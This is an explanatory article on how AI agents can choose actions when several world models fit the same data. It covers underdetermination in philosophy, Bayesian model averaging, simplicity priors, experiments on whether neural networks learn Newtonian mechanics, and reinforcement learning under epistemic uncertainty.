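# How AI systems should act when many world models fit the same data

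## What it means for several models to fit the same data

Underdetermination occurs when the available evidence fits two or more accounts of the world that cannot all be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* begins with a shopping example. Someone spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. This ambiguity usually does little harm, because no decision depends on the missing fact or because someone can check it. It becomes serious when the rival accounts favour opposite decisions. An AI system that plans its own actions, or that proposes explanations and treatments from scientific data, faces this problem whenever it chooses among options its data don't fully cover.

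### World models, mechanisms and interventions

A world model is an account, explicit or learned, of how a system's states change and how they respond to actions. *Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to P(next state | current state, action), the probability of each possible next state given the current state and the action taken. For a patient, the state might cover organ function and past treatment, and the action might be a dose of a drug.

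Kori and Russo (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* that researchers have applied the term "world model" to simulators, to programs that predict the next observation, and even to the knowledge implicit in a large generative model. They object that the shared label hides the difference between a predictor, which gives only what is likely to come next, and a causal model, which contains mechanisms. A mechanism is the part of a world model that explains why outcomes occur and determines what would happen under an intervention. An intervention is an action that sets a variable from outside rather than just observing its value.

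*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) constructs an abstract example that shows the difference between observing a variable and setting it. The example translates easily into medicine. Suppose that half of all patients are robust and half are frail. A doctor can see which is which, gives a drug only to the robust patients, and never records the reason. In the records, every treated patient recovers and no untreated patient does. One model explains this by saying that the drug causes recovery in anyone who takes it. A rival model attributes recovery to the patient's constitution, so robust people recover with or without the drug. Both models reproduce the records perfectly, including the proportions. But if the doctor gave the drug to everybody, all the patients would recover under the first model and only half would under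 the second. A program trained on the records could predict recovery in them without error and still have no basis for favouring either result.

### Identified questions

Two models are observationally equivalent when they give the same probabilities to everything that the current way of collecting data can show. Changing how data are collected can therefore end the equivalence. The drug model and the constitution model are equivalent for the clinic's records, but they predict different results for a trial that assigns the drug at random.

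For any body of data, there is a set of models that could have produced it. In *Position*, McCormick (2026) treats a question as identified when every model compatible with the data and the stated assumptions implies the same answer, and as partially identified when the compatible answers form a limited range. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) traces this criterion to a 1950 paper by Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl. The criterion applies to each question separately, so the data can settle one question without determining the whole model. In the shopping example, the number of oranges is only partially identified, because it may be anything from zero to five. Whether the number of apples is even is fully identified, because every basket that costs $10 contains an even number of apples.

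Whether an effect is identified also depends on the stated assumptions. If an analyst assumes that the doctor chose patients without regard to their health, the constitution model is ruled out and the drug's effect becomes identified. The clinic's records can't be used to test that assumption, and in this case it is false.

Some differences between models are harmless. Kori and Russo describe a robot that watches a red block and a blue block. One model may store the red block in its first slot and another in its second, but after relabelling the two yield identical predictions and decisions. *Underdetermination in Science*, a chapter from an ethics book, makes the same point with temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Models that fit the same data cause trouble for an agent when they predict different effects for the same action.

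### Duhem, Quine and Goodman

Philosophers described this problem long before machine learning. Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, argued in 1906 that experiments cannot force the choice of a theory. Physicists test hypotheses together with assumptions about instruments and background conditions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is wrong, but not which one. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, postulated another planet, and found Neptune. They tried the same remedy for Mercury, but the planet they postulated, Vulcan, did not exist. Duhem added that refuting one of two rival theories does not prove the other, because physicists can never be sure they have considered every possibility. In 1951, the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's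 beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, and held that anyone can keep any belief, whatever happens, by adjusting enough of the others.

Nelson Goodman's 1955 puzzle is the closest in form to the problem of choosing an action. A thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a certain future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after that date.

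Philosophers disagree about whether such rivals are common in real science or merely contrived. Some have offered recipes for constructing a rival to any theory. In André Kukla's version, roughly, the rival to a theory T is that T holds while somebody is observing and quite different laws hold when nobody is. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that rivals of this sort are parasitic, since all their predictions come from T, and superfluous, since whatever they add has no observable consequences. John Norton suspects that a rival that takes only a few lines to construct may be the original theory in different notation. Philip Kitcher wants to see an actual competitor before he gives up any confidence in a theory. On the other side, John Earman points to cosmological models with different overall shapes that no observer could tell apart, even one who lived forever, and Kyle Stanford argues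 from the historical record that scientists have repeatedly overlooked alternatives that their evidence supported equally well.

The objections count against a very strong thesis, that every theory has rivals that no possible evidence could distinguish from it. But an agent faces a problem whenever its current data can't distinguish between two models that disagree about an action it is considering. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the term "transient underdetermination" for ties that hold only on present evidence, and historical examples of these are hard to dismiss. McCormick's example is the miasma theory, which blamed epidemics on bad air. Foul smells, damp and crowding did predict outbreaks, and cleaning up often improved health. The germ theory fitted the same facts, because sewage and crowding also spread microbes. The two theories disagree about what happens if a city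 removes the smell but leaves the contaminated water, which a city might plausibly do. The germ theory was not an artificial rival constructed to fit the same data. Scientists had to compare water sources, and later culture microbes in laboratories, to tell the two theories apart.

### An example: choosing a dose

Suppose an agent must set the dose of a drug. Its records cover doses from 0 to 5, and two models, A and B, fit them. Over that range the models give the same probability to every outcome, and both predict a net benefit to the patient of 5 units at dose 5. At higher doses, model A predicts that the benefit keeps rising, reaching 8 at dose 8, while model B predicts that the drug becomes toxic, with a net benefit of −20 at dose 8. Before looking at the records, the agent gives A a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.1. It can also run a small test that reveals which model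 is true but reduces the net benefit by 1, and then choose the better dose.

| Action | Payoff if A is true | Payoff if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Take dose 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take dose 8 | 8 | −20 |
| Test, then take the better dose | 7 (dose 8, less 1) | 4 (dose 5, less 1) |

The data identify the payoff of dose 5 but not of dose 8. If the agent also allowed models in which the toxicity is milder, the compatible payoffs for dose 8 would fill the range from −20 to 8, and its payoff would be partially identified.

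Like Goodman's grue, Model B matches its rival on every case examined so far and differs from it on later ones. But Model B is not contrived, since many drugs help at low doses and harm at high ones. The same problem arises outside medicine. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) notes that a learned world model can be exact on everything an agent encounters in use, while all the ambiguity lies in actions the agent has not tried.

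### Exact ties, near-ties and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the effect of data on the probabilities of competing models. The probability of a model before the data is its prior, and its probability after the data is its posterior:

P(A | data) = P(data | A) × P(A) / P(data)

Writing the same line for B and dividing one by the other removes P(data), which is usually the hardest term to calculate:

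P(A | data) / P(B | data) = (P(data | A) / P(data | B)) × (P(A) / P(B))

The posterior odds of model A over model B equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the data are under A than under B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* stresses that the evidence affects the comparison only through this ratio. When observations are independent, their separate ratios multiply.

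In the dose example, A and B give every outcome at doses 0 to 5 the same probability, so each new patient in that range multiplies the odds by exactly 1. The prior probability of A is 0.9, which gives odds of 9 to 1 in its favour, and the odds are still 9 to 1 after a hundred or a million more such patients. The rule is working correctly, but anyone who saw a probability of 0.9 next to a dataset of a million patients might well mistake the agent's starting opinion for a tested result.

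McCormick gives an example from the history of genetics in which two models fit the same data equally well. Gregor Mendel crossed hybrid pea plants and obtained round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green seeds in the proportions 9:3:3:1, which follow from a rule about how parents transmit hereditary factors. A rival model leaves out heredity and represents shape and colour as two weighted coins, each with a probability of 3/4 of landing on the dominant trait (round, or yellow). The coins give 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16 round yellow seeds, 3/16 for each of the mixed types and 1/16 wrinkled green, the same proportions as Mendel's rule. McCormick's simulation uses 6,000 offspring of this cross, but even 6 million would favour neither model. Crossing a hybrid with a wrinkled green plant would distinguish them, because Mendel's rule then predicts equal numbers of the four types, while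 the coins still give 9:3:3:1.

When two models make nearly the same predictions, evidence separates them slowly. If the true model predicts a side effect in 50% of patients, a rival predicts it in 52%, and the agent starts with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the rival, each patient multiplies the odds for the true model by about 1.0008 on average. After roughly 8,500 patients, the odds typically reach 99 to 1 in favour of the true model. If the rival predicts 50.1% instead, the same shift takes about 3.4 million patients, because the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the general result that, as evidence accumulates, the probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach zero. This result does not apply to a rival that makes the same predictions as the true model for that evidence.

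With a thousand patients, a near-tie and an exact tie can look the same, because in both cases two models fit the data about equally well. Inspecting the fit more closely does not help much. Telling the two kinds of tie apart requires checking whether the models give different probabilities to anything that the current way of collecting data could record.

The data leave the odds between any two equivalent models unchanged, but an agent's overall belief about an unidentified question can still change if its prior links that question to something the data do reveal. Suppose that low doses show which of two chemical families a drug belongs to, that the agent thinks the families equally likely, and that it expects 90% of drugs in one family and 50% in the other to be safe at dose 8. It begins with a probability of 0.7 that the drug is safe. If the records show that the drug is in the safer family,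 the probability rises to 0.9, and further low-dose records do not change it. The whole rise depends on the assumed link between family and safety, which low doses cannot test. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) reports the general lesson, from the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Dale Poirier, that Bayesian analysis can proceed with models that the data do not identify, but the data are then uninformative about some of the models' parameters.

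### Five positions on what to do

The agent still has to pick a dose, and there are five main views about how.

- Choose one model: select a single candidate, by its simplicity or by some other built-in preference, and act as if it were true.
- Average over all of them: weight each model's prediction by its posterior probability, a method known as Bayesian model averaging, and take the action with the best expected payoff.
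- Guard against the worst: choose the action whose outcome under the least favourable plausible model is best, which is the worst-case or maxmin rule.
- Claim only what all the models agree on: assert the conclusions that hold in every surviving model, and report a range of answers for everything else.
- Experiment: before committing, look for an observation or intervention on which the models' predictions differ widely, as *Why Conclusions Diverge from the Same Observations* (2026) recommends, and carry it out if the answer is worth the cost.

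## Choosing one model by simplicity or built-in bias

An agent that picks one model and acts as if it were true chooses dose 8, because model A is the more probable of the two and dose 8 has the best payoff under it. The agent ignores the loss that model B predicts, so it would choose the same dose if that loss were 2,000 instead of 20. It also has no reason to run the test, which only lowers the payoff under model A.

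Much of science and most of engineering rely on choosing a single model. An engineer designing a bridge uses one theory of mechanics, not a weighted mixture of several. A single model takes less computation than many, and other people can check the reasoning that leads from it to a decision.

Simplicity also has a good record as a guide to which model to pick. Newton's law of gravitation replaced separate rules for planets, moons, tides and falling bodies. Mendel's rule for peas is correct, and it is a shorter account than the two weighted coins when both have to cover many kinds of cross. For a single cross between hybrids, the coins are arguably simpler, but they need new weights for each further kind of cross, while Mendel's rule stays the same.

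Any learner needs preferences among models. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) builds on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996. Roughly, if any function could have generated the data, no learning algorithm predicts unseen cases better on average than any other. An algorithm does well only on the kinds of function it tends to produce from limited data, and this tendency is its inductive bias. The agent in the dose example needs some preference between A and B before it can predict anything about dose 8. A defender of the single-model rule can fairly ask what would be better than a preference for simple models, and can also hope that good learners end up with the same model whatever bias they start with, which would make the choice of bias much less important.

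### Measuring simplicity in bits

To make simplicity exact, one can write each model as a computer program and count the bits. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. In 1964 the American researcher Ray Solomonoff turned program length into a prior. A program p that is |p| bits long gets the weight 2^(−|p|), which is the chance of producing it by tossing a fair coin for each bit. The prior weight of the data is then the sum over every program that outputs them:

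m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p that output x

Goodman's emeralds can be encoded as a program's output, with 0 for each green emerald and 1 for each blue one. Suppose "print 0 forever" takes 12 bits. The grue program, "print 0 a thousand times, then 1 forever", needs perhaps 15 bits more, about 10 of them to specify the arbitrary number 1,000. After a thousand green emeralds, both programs still fit, with weights of 2^(−12) and 2^(−27). If they are the only candidates, the odds that the next emerald is green are 2^15 to 1, or 32,768 to 1.

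Solomonoff's method keeps every program that fits the data and adds up their weighted predictions. Someone who wants a single model takes the shortest program. A result in *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) makes this choice look reasonable. Given the data, the probability that they came from a program at least k bits longer than the shortest one is at most a constant times 2^(−k). There are many long programs, but their weights shrink fast enough that together they never outweigh the short ones.

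Real data contain noise, so a practical description consists of a model and the data encoded using that model. An outcome to which the model gave probability P takes −log₂ P bits to encode. The minimum description length principle is to choose the model that makes the total description shortest. This is also the model with the highest posterior, provided that each model's prior is 2 to the minus its length in bits. In the dose example, A and B fit the records equally well, so the encoded data are equally long for both and only the lengths of the models differ. Prior odds of 9 to 1 correspond to a difference of about 3.2 bits.

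### Simplicity depends on the language

A three-bit difference is small, and a change of programming language could easily reverse it. Goodman saw the same difficulty in ordinary words. Speakers who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" (blue before the date and green after) would find those words basic and would need a date to define "green". Similarly, on a computer whose basic print instruction changes its output after the thousandth symbol, the 12-bit program predicts a blue emerald and the 27-bit program predicts a green one.

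The standard reply is the invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, as *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) recounts. Suppose U and V are two universal computers, machines that can run any program given a suitable interpreter. A program for V also runs on U if an interpreter for V comes first. The shortest program on U is therefore longer than the shortest on V by at most the length of that interpreter, and the same holds the other way round:

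|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c, for all data x

The constant c depends on the two machines but not on the data. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example of the programming languages LISP and Python, where the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. A regularity that saves a million bits will count as a regularity in either language.

The theorem guarantees little when the data are short. Each extra bit of length halves a model's prior weight, so if translating between two machines takes a 1,000-bit interpreter, switching machines can change the prior odds between two models by a factor of 2^1,000, roughly 1 followed by 301 zeros. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), a defence of Solomonoff's approach, concedes that for a short sequence and any finite continuation, there is a machine that predicts exactly that continuation.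 It proposes placing existing knowledge before the new data. If an agent conditions on the whole of science, its data are never short, and the choice of machine should hardly affect its predictions.

This helps with the dose only if the existing knowledge is relevant to high doses, for example through records of similar drugs. The theorem supports convergence on the next items in the sequence the agent is already observing. That sequence contains only low doses, so the choice between A and B still depends on the original 3.2 bits. This is why some writers treat simplicity as an assumption to declare.

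No program can compute K(x) for every x, so a real agent must approximate it. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) shows that no computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as Solomonoff's prior. Defenders point to long-run convergence to answer the worry about language, and to approximations to answer the worry about computability. They can't give both answers, because the approximations lack the convergence that the first answer needs.

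### Networks that learned to predict orbits

Neural networks have biases that nobody specified as a prior. These biases come from the architecture, the data format and the training procedure, and researchers have to run experiments to find out what they favour. Planetary motion is a good test because there are two well-known accounts of it. Johannes Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the ellipses from a force proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. Both accounts predict where a planet will be, but only Newton's applies to other problems.

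Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters and learned to predict the next position of each planet from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999. (R² measures how closely predictions follow the true values, and 1 is a perfect match.)

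To find out whether the network had learned Newton's mechanics or something else, the team devised an inductive bias probe. The probe starts from a proposed world model, here that a planet's motion depends only on a state made up of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The team created many small datasets in which the output is some function of that state. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the network on each dataset, meaning they trained it a little further, and had it predict the outputs for new inputs. A few examples fit many functions, so no single prediction counts as correct. But if the network has a bias towards the proposed state, its predictions across all the datasets should be similar for inputs with similar states and usually different for inputs with different states. For comparison, the team ran the same procedure on a simple model that receives the true state directly.

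With 100 datasets of 100 examples each, the transformer did badly. It often gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

The team then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the gravitational force, using true values from about 10,000 solar systems, and ran a program that searches for the formula that best matches the network's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got five different laws, none of them Newton's. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses, so it did not depend on distance. The model with access to the true state yielded the correct law in all five samples, so the task was feasible.

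Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network relied on piecemeal rules that worked for its task. Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how such rules arise. Networks trained on records of games nearly always proposed legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned them to reconstruct the board, they often got it wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had learned roughly which moves were legal, which was all that predicting the next move required.

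They also gave a small version of the force test to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were leading language models in 2025. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and 10 of the 450 force values, with no hint that these values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the remaining values were poor.

### Force or ellipse

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the transformer had failed to learn Newton's law. The data format was part of the cause. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own code with random starting values, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of the codes recovered the true coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86. With positions this imprecise,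 a network can hardly calculate the distances it needs to work out gravity.

Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers instead. They also added small random errors to the past positions during training, so that the network would learn to correct its own mistakes before they built up. Prediction improved, but the force law did not appear until they shortened the context, the stretch of past positions that the network receives. In Newton's mechanics, the current position and the one just before it are enough to calculate the next if the time step is short. They therefore compared contexts of 2 and 100 positions, and checked how well a linear readout of the network's internal activity matched the forces on the planet and the dimensions of its ellipse.

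| Past positions supplied | Match to forces (R²) | Match to ellipse (R²) | Error in predicting orbits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 | higher |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 | lower |

The same architecture produced a force model or an ellipse model depending on how many past positions it could use. The ellipse model predicted these orbits better because a curve fitted through a hundred points is less affected by noise than a force calculated from two. Ranking the two networks by predictive score would have favored the ellipse model, which does not represent the mechanism behind the orbits.

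The difference would matter after an intervention. Suppose a spacecraft in orbit fires its engine briefly. A model that uses the gravitational force can calculate the new path from two positions recorded after the burn. A curve fitted through the last hundred positions would mix points from the old and new orbits and match neither. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanistic models would do better in such unfamiliar conditions, but they did not test this. Their expectation agrees with Vafa's comparison in MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* of Newton and Kepler. Vafa says both had models that worked well on one task, but Newton's ideas also worked on new ones.

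The two teams interpret the original failure differently. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a commentary on the paper, Liu argues that world models are not unique and that the transformer had learned Kepler's model. He points out that people catch a ball by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. He is right that a good ellipse model is a world model of a kind. But the near-perfect match to ellipses comes from networks that his team had retrained with continuous coordinates, so it doesn't show that the original network had a coherent model. Vafa and colleagues also note that several accounts of the state may be readable from the same network, and that a linear readout can't show which of them the network uses. Even the less favoured account could be read from each of Liu's networks with an R² of about 0.9.

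The successful bias also came from people who knew the answer. Liu and colleagues argue that smoothness, stability and a short memory are very general assumptions that contain little physics. But they tried a context of exactly 2 because Newton's equation has that form, and they would have chosen a different length if they had gone by predictive score. Vafa and colleagues mention that Pablo Lemos and colleagues had earlier recovered the law of gravitation from orbital data, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. An AI scientist working on an unknown system would have no such guidance on which bias to adopt.

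### When separately trained networks reach the same theory

Liu's commentary suggests that training on more varied tasks could also produce Newton's model. Extending an ellipse works for a single planet but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. Fu, Liu and Tegmark (2025), in *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?*, had already studied how such variety affects the theories that networks form.

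Each "AI scientist" is a neural network, and the networks differ only in the random numbers they start from. For each physical system, a network learns one function S of position and velocity. A final layer, shared by all the systems, predicts acceleration as a weighted sum of 172 candidate terms built from S and its derivatives. S and the weights in that layer make up the network's theory. Physics has two standard theories of this type. In the Hamiltonian version, S is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy, and in the Lagrangian version it is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. The researchers could classify a network by checking whether the two energies had the same sign or opposite signs in its S.

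They trained 1,000 networks, starting with a weight on a spring and adding a new system every 10,000 training steps. The added systems were a pendulum, a body moving under gravity, a spring obeying relativity, and two invented systems. Each network had to fit all the systems it had been given so far with the same final layer. On the spring and the pendulum, more than 90% of the networks arrived at a Hamiltonian form. As harder systems were added, most switched to a Lagrangian one. The number of terms that contributed significantly also fell, but more than six remained at the end, compared with two in the textbook formula.

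Fu and colleagues then measured how well each textbook theory accounted for the networks' internal activity. For the two invented systems, the Lagrangian had R² values of 0.98 and 0.93, compared with 0.82 and 0.87 for the Hamiltonian. For a double pendulum, which they tested separately, the Lagrangian had 0.97 and the Hamiltonian 0.73. For the relativistic spring, the two were almost equal, with 0.9999 for the Lagrangian and 0.9995 for the Hamiltonian.

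These results support the idea that varied data narrow the range of theories, much as further crosses favour Mendel's rule over the coins. They are weaker evidence that independent learners find the truth. The Hamiltonian formula requires particular coordinates, and the data used different ones. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the Hamiltonian could not fit the harder systems in those coordinates, so its decline is not very surprising. All the networks also shared one architecture and the same set of 172 possible terms. In ordinary mechanics the two theories are equivalent, so an agent would act the same way whichever it chose.

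The early stage of the experiment is more instructive for an agent with limited data. After training on the pendulum, more than nine in ten networks had the same form, but most lost it when more systems were added. Their agreement reflected a shared bias and a narrow set of examples, so it was not evidence that the data had ruled out other forms.

### Whether capable networks converge

The broader claim that good learners end up alike is known as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. A network's representation of an input is the list of numbers it computes internally for that input. The hypothesis holds that as networks become more capable, their representations approach a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network learned from images and another from text. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence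 for convergence overwhelming, but notes that researchers disagree about what the networks converge to. Others dispute how much converges. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out that larger networks score higher on similarity by chance, because they have more dimensions and more layers in which to find a match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling which image went with which caption, and corrected the scores for 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with language ability then dropped from 0.86 to 0.45 for a common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for a measure of whether two networks place the same items close together. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) found that networks also come to agree on which items link up across the whole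 collection, but much less on the distances between them. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to both papers in *From Plato to Aristotle*. They show that the correction for chance can remove a real trend, and that the measure of large-scale links mostly repeats the one for close neighbours. They regard overall convergence as an open question.

In one of these studies that deals directly with world models, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens in five simulated tasks, such as pushing an object or moving a rope. The networks received their images through different vision systems. Those with transformer-based vision grew more alike during training, but one with an older convolutional design remained different. That network also planned poorly, with a 26% success rate on the pushing task against at least 68%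 for the others, so its difference may partly reflect poor performance. Still, the result fits a modest reading of convergence, in which networks that share a design and data come to organise the data similarly. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) likewise warns against inferring a single underlying reality from such agreement. Networks with similar representations can also make different predictions about actions outside their data. For example, two networks trained on the clinic's records could agree completely on which patients resemble each other but give opposite answers about dose 8.

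## Averaging over the models by their probability

An agent that averages over the models compares actions by their expected payoffs. With probabilities of 0.9 for model A and 0.1 for model B, the two doses are worth:

dose 5: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5

dose 8: 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−20) = 5.2

The agent narrowly prefers dose 8, which it would also take if it trusted model A alone. If the loss under model B were 2,000 instead of 20, dose 8 would be worth about −193 and the agent would take dose 5. If the agent can run the test, testing first is worth 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7, so it should do that. Suppose for now that it has to choose without testing.

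### Predictions and choices

Bayesian model averaging is the general form of this rule for predictions. The sum runs over every model M:

P(outcome | action, data) = Σ P(outcome | action, M) × P(M | data)

For choices, payoffs take the place of probabilities:

value(action) = Σ payoff(action, M) × P(M | data)

In the clinic example, one model predicts that everybody would recover if the doctor treated everybody, and the other predicts that half would. If the two models are equally probable, the averaged chance that the next patient recovers is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 75%. This is the best forecast for a single patient, even though neither model predicts it. Its expected squared error is 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of either 100% or 50%.

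If the doctor treats a thousand people, either all of them will recover or about 500 will, because the same model is true for every patient. An agent that gives each patient an independent 75% chance of recovery will wrongly expect about 750 recoveries, and will badly underestimate the chance of a very good or very bad total.

Averaging is optimal if the prior is right. Suppose 100 drugs have the same low-dose records, and 90 of them follow model A and 10 follow model B. Giving dose 8 of each drug yields 90 × 8 − 10 × 20 = 520, and giving dose 5 yields 500. No other rule for choosing between the two doses can beat 520 on average, because the records look the same for every drug. In any problem, averaging takes the action with the highest expected payoff for each set of data that might arrive, so it also does best on average over all of them. The guarantee disappears if the prior is wrong.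 If only 85 of the drugs follow model A, giving dose 8 yields 380, while giving dose 5 still yields 500.

### How much depends on the prior

Let p be the probability of model A. Dose 8 is the better choice when

8p − 20(1 − p) > 5

which simplifies to p > 25/28, or about 0.893. The agent's prior is 0.9, just above the threshold. The low-dose records can't move it, so a colleague with the same records and a prior of 0.88 would correctly choose dose 5.

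The margin looks even thinner in bits, since the prior odds amount to 3.17 bits of description length and the threshold odds of 25 to 3 amount to 3.06. Program lengths are whole numbers of bits. If model B's program is three bits longer than model A's, the odds are 8 to 1 and the agent should take dose 5. One more bit raises the odds to 16 to 1, and the agent should then take dose 8.

Some decisions are less sensitive to the prior. If model B predicted a payoff of 0 at dose 8 instead of −20, the threshold would be 0.625, and people with priors anywhere from 0.7 to 0.99 would agree on dose 8. Calculating the threshold shows whether a disagreement about priors affects the decision. With the original payoff of −20 it does, so the averaged value of 5.2 mostly reflects the agent's initial opinion.

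### Averaging models is not averaging actions

Suppose an obstacle blocks the road in front of a driverless car. Two equally probable models disagree about whether the gap around it is on the left or the right. A crash has a loss of 100, and braking has a loss of 1.

| Action | Gap on the left | Gap on the right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass on the left | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| Pass on the right | −100 | 0 | −50 |
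| Drive straight on | −100 | −100 | −100 |
| Brake | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Suppose steering left around an obstacle is the best action under one model, and steering right is the best under another. A program that averaged the two steering angles would drive straight into the obstacle, the worst action under both models. Bayesian averaging instead averages each action's payoff across the models, weighted by the models' probabilities, and in this case selects braking. Braking is not the best action under either model, so an agent that chose only among the models' best actions would never consider it.

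### Acting in one of many possible environments

The same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers usually describe the program's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In a partially observable version (POMDP), some of that information is hidden from the agent. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, pointed out that limited training turns an MDP into a POMDP. Even an agent that sees the whole state doesn't know which environment it is in, because several fit its training equally well. The researchers called this an epistemic POMDP, "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's own ignorance.

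Their introductory example is a robot that has to find the otters in a zoo. It can peek through the windows of the enclosures, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or it can read a hand-drawn map. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so standard training teaches it to rely on maps instead of peeking. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if this happens more than 5% of the time, peeking is better.

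Formally, each episode of an epistemic POMDP begins with a random draw of an environment M from the posterior P(M | D), where D is the training data. The environment stays the same until the episode ends, and the agent is not told which one it is. The value of a policy π, a rule for choosing actions throughout the episode, is

J(π) = Σ J_M(π) × P(M | D)

where J_M(π) is the total reward that the policy can expect in environment M. This is the averaging rule again, applied to whole policies instead of single actions. Ghosh and colleagues prove that J(π) equals the policy's expected reward in the real environment, provided that the prior is right.

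They also prove that a policy can be optimal in almost every possible environment and still do badly on average. Suppose that switching earns a reward of 1 per step in 90% of environments and −20 in the rest, while staying always earns 0. The policy "always switch" is optimal with 90% probability, but its average reward is −1.1 per step. A policy that picks between switching and staying at random averages −0.55.

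In another of their constructions, the best policy for an agent without memory is to take an action that is optimal in neither of two equally probable environments. The agent can stay, for a reward of 0, or switch in one of two ways. One switch gives 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, and the other does the reverse. Either switch averages −0.5, so the agent does best to stay. An agent that remembers its rewards can do better by trying one switch, at an expected loss of 0.5, and from then on using whichever switch gives 1.

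Memory also helped in an experiment where an agent had to name the category of a clothing picture. It had up to 20 guesses and lost a point for each wrong one. Ghosh and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on 10,000 pictures. When its first guess about a new picture was wrong, it repeated that guess until it ran out of guesses, because the best policy during training was always to give the one correct answer. Two simple variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried the categories in order from most to least probable.

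Suppose only two categories are plausible, with probabilities of 64% and 36%. Always guessing the more likely one loses 0.36 × 20 = 7.2 points on average, while switching after a mistake loses 0.36. An agent with no memory does best by guessing at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, here 4 to 3, which loses about 0.96.

Being able to adapt also changes the dose decision. Suppose the agent will treat N patients in turn, and the first patient to receive dose 8 will reveal which model is true for everyone. If model A is correct, each later patient gains an extra 3 units. Trying dose 8 on the first patient is then worthwhile whenever the probability of model A exceeds 25/(25 + 3N). This threshold is 0.893 for one patient, as before, about 0.45 for ten, and about 0.08 for a hundred. With a hundred patients, an averaging agent would give the first one dose 8 even if it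 was 90% sure that the dose was toxic. The calculation is correct, but it allows gains to later patients to offset the harm to the first, and someone who objects to that has to change the payoffs or use a different rule.

### The LEEP algorithm and its results

An exact solution requires a posterior over whole environments, which is infeasible to compute for tasks with images. Ghosh and colleagues therefore devised an approximation, LEEP (Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP). It trains four policies, each on a different random sample of the training levels, so that each represents one guess about the environment. A combined policy gives each action the highest probability that any of the four assigns it, then rescales these probabilities to sum to 1. During training, each policy receives its usual reward minus a penalty for differing from the combined policy.

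LEEP was tested on four games from Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels and were then tested on new ones. LEEP clearly outperformed PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO became worse on new levels than the random policy it had started from, while LEEP did not.

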